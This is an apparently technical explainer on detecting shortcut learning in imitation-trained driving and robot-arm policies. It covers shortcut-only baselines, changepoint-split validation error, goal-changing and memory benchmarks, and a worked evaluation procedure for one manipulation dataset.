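Closed-loop benchmarks need a shortcut-only baseline too. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) ran a car on ten Bench2Drive routes at a constant 5 m/s, ignoring all sensors and steering towards the next point on the route. The car's driving score was 48.57, compared with 52.37 for VAD and 53.42 for UniAD.

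The benchmark's software was partly responsible, because its default controller could override a planner's steering and steer towards the route point instead. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues disabled this, UniAD's score fell to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed (52.49). They also found that the comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight planners. Newer planners score much higher. One that uses only sensors and the route reaches 94.47 on the full set of 220 routes, so the benchmark can still distinguish strong planners from weak ones.

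Driving evaluation in 2026 combines both kinds of test. *Lao Siji* (2026) evaluates its policy on NAVSIM and in three closed-loop simulators. The simulators reconstruct real scenes and render what the cameras would see along the policy's own path. In at least one of them, however, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the policy.

### Splitting the validation error

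Validation error on recorded data is more informative when engineers report it separately for different kinds of frame. In the 2021 CARLA experiments by Wen and colleagues, the history policy had higher error than the single-frame policy on changepoint frames and lower error on other frames. Comparing both with a policy trained with extra weight on changepoints shows how misleading the average error was.

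| Policy, with speed as an input | Error on all frames (×0.01) | Error on changepoint frames (×0.01) | Success in closed loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 1.395 | 4.808 | 33.0 |
| Single-frame | 1.464 | 4.222 | 42.7 |
| History, APE weighting | 1.537 | 3.731 | 43.4 |

The average error reverses the correct order of the policies, while the error on changepoint frames ranks them correctly. When the experiment was run without the speed input, both errors gave the correct order.

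The average depends on how common changepoints are. If they make up a share p of the frames, then

average error = p · (changepoint error) + (1 − p) · (error on other frames).

Here p is 0.1. The history policy's error is 0.586 higher than the single-frame policy's on changepoints and 0.141 lower elsewhere, in the table's units. The two averages would be equal at p = 0.141 / (0.586 + 0.141), or about 0.19. If changepoints had made up a fifth of the validation set, the same single-frame policy would have had the lower average error.

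Since APE selects the frames on which copying fails, a split that does not depend on past actions is also useful. Li and colleagues added road map recognition to the training of a simple camera-based planner and split the results by driving command. The collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight driving. Because most of the dataset is straight driving, the overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, and anyone who looked only at that figure would have discarded a change that made turns safer.

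### Changing the goal but not the past

Closed-loop tests can also expose copying, for example by keeping a car's history the same and changing its destination. A planner that merely extends its past motion will miss most of the new destinations.

Zhou and colleagues built such a test in 2025 from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. Each scenario begins with one second of history. They kept the same starting point and searched the lane map for other destinations, about as far away as the original, that the car could reach by changing lanes, turning or going straight. This expanded their test set from 3,888 scenarios (Test4k) to about 9,096 (Causality9k).

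MTR is an imitation-trained model that predicts six possible paths from the map and recent traffic movements. In a closed-loop simulator, it reached the destination in 51% of Test4k scenarios and 21% of Causality9k scenarios. When it followed the predicted path that ended nearest the destination, its success rate on Causality9k rose to 31%.

The fall from 51% to 21% looks like strong evidence of copying, but MTR does not receive the destination as an input. Suppose a planner always heads for the original destination and never reaches any of the new ones. Its expected success rate on Causality9k is

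0.51 × 3,888 / 9,096 ≈ 0.22,

which is almost what Zhou and colleagues measured. A planner that reads the traffic perfectly well but doesn't know where to go would get the same score. Choosing the path nearest the destination is fairer, although MTR never learned to plan for a destination. The cleanest use of the benchmark would be to test planners that receive the destination in training and compare their success on old and new destinations.

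Zhou and colleagues' planner, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning, does receive the destination. It succeeded in 58% of Test4k scenarios and 50% of Causality9k scenarios. Completion rates alone don't show that it also collided in 22% of Causality9k scenarios and left the road in 27%, compared with 16% and 9% for the imitation planner that chose the nearest path.

The simulator limits the scores. A car replaying the human driver's path reached the destination in 99.8% of Test4k scenarios when the other cars also followed their recordings, but in only 82.3% when simulated drivers controlled them. The drop came mostly from collisions, since a replayed car cannot react to the simulated drivers. Running the expert's recorded actions through a simulator is an easy way to discover such a limit.

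*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai et al., 2026) tests robot arms at four levels of change to the scene. A robot watches a video of a person doing a task, then performs it in the same scene, with the objects moved, with different objects of the same kind, or with objects that require a different method. Repeating the demonstrated motion can succeed only at the first level. Across nine models, performance was stable over the first three levels and collapsed at the fourth. The stable scores suggest that the models did not rely on simple replay at the first level. The collapse is harder to interpret, since a robot that fails to fill a cup from a tap may just be unable to operate the tap.

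### Memory tests that a policy without memory can pass

A memory test is informative only if a policy without memory fails it. *Rethinking Progression of Memory State in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) introduced LIBERO-Mem, a set of ten simulated tasks in which the robot has to keep track of objects and what it has already done. For example, it must put a bowl on a plate seven times in one task and swap two bowls using an empty plate in another.

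*ActMem-VLA* reports that π0.5, which acts on the current observation alone, succeeded nearly 100% of the time on several of these tasks. The benchmark allowed 600 steps per attempt, and a policy could succeed by repeating a cycle of movements without counting. A policy that never stops can pass whenever the required cycles fit within 600 steps. If each cycle takes 80 steps, it can pass tasks that require up to seven cycles.

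The remedy in *ActMem-VLA* is a separate limit for each task,

B = min(600, 20 · ⌈Q / 20⌉),

where Q is the 95th percentile of the lengths of the training demonstrations and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If Q is 243 steps, the limit is 260. Under these limits, π0.5 averaged 65.2% over the ten tasks. MemoryVLA, which stores past observations, averaged 49.5%, and ActMem-VLA, which stores past actions, averaged 80.8%.

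Tighter time limits exclude policies that need extra time, but a policy that repeats the motion at the demonstrators' pace can still finish in time. This may be one reason π0.5 kept such a high average. A stricter test requires the robot to stop after the right number of cycles and do something else. In three of the four physical tasks in *ActMem-VLA*, the robot must repeat a motion two or three times and then perform a different final action.

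Even without memory, π0.5 succeeded in 85% of trials when it had to lift and return a bowl twice and then press a button. It succeeded in only 30% with three lifts, and in 15% when it had to press a button three times and then move aside. Success on the two-lift task is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses memory, which the researchers discovered only because they ran a memoryless policy on it.

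LIBERO-Mem has another weakness, according to *HeLM* (2026). In some tasks the policy can see where the object is and doesn't have to remember it, which probably explains why π0.5 succeeded in 85% to 90% of attempts at them. Over all ten tasks, π0.5 averaged 36.5% in *HeLM*, compared with 65.2% in *ActMem-VLA*. The two groups trained and tested the model separately, so a memoryless policy's score from one paper is not a suitable baseline for a memory policy in another.

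Removing the memory from an otherwise identical policy gives more direct evidence. In *ActMem-VLA*, this lowered success on the seven-repetition task from 80.0% to 38.3%. On a task of moving three bowls in turn, success rose from 45.0% to 50.0%. The memory helped with counting, but there is no sign that it helped with moving the bowls.

### A procedure for one dataset

Suppose a laboratory has 400 demonstrations of a robot arm putting either a cup or a bowl on a shelf, depending on the instruction. Both objects are always on the table. The operators filmed most of the cup demonstrations from the left and most of the bowl demonstrations from the right. The policy receives the instruction, the gripper's state and the last 16 images, recorded at ten per second. The suspected shortcuts are past actions, the gripper's state and the camera view.

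#### Baselines

The engineers first set aside 80 whole demonstrations and train four models on the other 320:

- an action-only model;
- a model that predicts the action from the gripper's state alone;
- a classifier that predicts the instruction from the first image;
- a single-frame policy with the same architecture as the history policy.

Since both objects are always present, a classifier that predicts the instruction well must be using the camera view or some other feature of the scene.

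The evaluation also needs a baseline that controls the robot, and the simplest one replays a recorded demonstration for the requested object without using the cameras. If replay succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, a policy's success in 15 does not show that it can find the object. The test would need more varied object positions to be useful.

#### Frames to report separately

The next step is to compare all the action predictors on the held-out demonstrations, with separate errors for

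- changepoint frames, with a cut-off chosen from a plot of APE;
- frames within half a second of the gripper opening or closing;
- the first second, when the arm has to start from rest;
- all other frames.

Each error should come with the number of demonstrations behind it, because 100 neighbouring frames from one demonstration are not 100 independent tests.

#### Correlations to break

The engineers then run the policy in the familiar set-up and in several altered ones, changing one thing at a time. To test whether it relies on the camera view, they film from the right and ask for the cup. To test whether it relies on the gripper's state, they make the gripper close beside the cup and see whether the arm goes back for it. To test whether it relies on past actions, they hold the arm still for two seconds mid-reach, so that all 16 images show a motionless arm. When they let go, a policy that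 copies its past actions will tend to stay still. The rollout test can provide further evidence.

Every altered test needs a control to check whether the robot has the required skill. If the robot picks up the bowl when asked for the cup, the engineers can remove the bowl and repeat the request from the same view to see whether the robot can pick up the cup at all. Fang and colleagues similarly removed familiar objects in LIBERO. For the motionless arm, the single-frame policy is a suitable control because it has no earlier images to copy from.

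The number of trials limits how small a drop in success an evaluation can detect. With 20 trials per condition, a fall from 18 successes to 9 would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006 in Fisher's exact test), but a fall from 18 to 15 could easily occur by chance (p = 0.41).

| Result | What the engineers can say | What they cannot yet say |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut-only model scores about as well as the policy | This benchmark does not show that the policy uses anything else | That the policy uses the shortcut |
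| The history policy is worse than the single-frame policy on changepoints and better elsewhere | The errors fit copying, and the average hides them | That copying causes failures on the robot |
| Success falls when they break one correlation, and the control succeeds | The policy relies on that correlation in this set-up | That it is the only shortcut |
| Both the altered test and its control fail | The policy cannot handle the altered set-up | Whether a shortcut or a missing skill is to blame |
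| Success stays the same when they break the correlation | They found no large dependence on it under these conditions | That the policy would withstand a larger change |

If the policy fails the camera test, the engineers may record more cups from the right and retrain it. If it then passes the same test, this shows that the new demonstrations covered that view. To find out whether the policy still uses the view to choose the object, they need to test it on a pairing they kept out of both rounds of training, such as a third camera position or a new object filmed from only one side.
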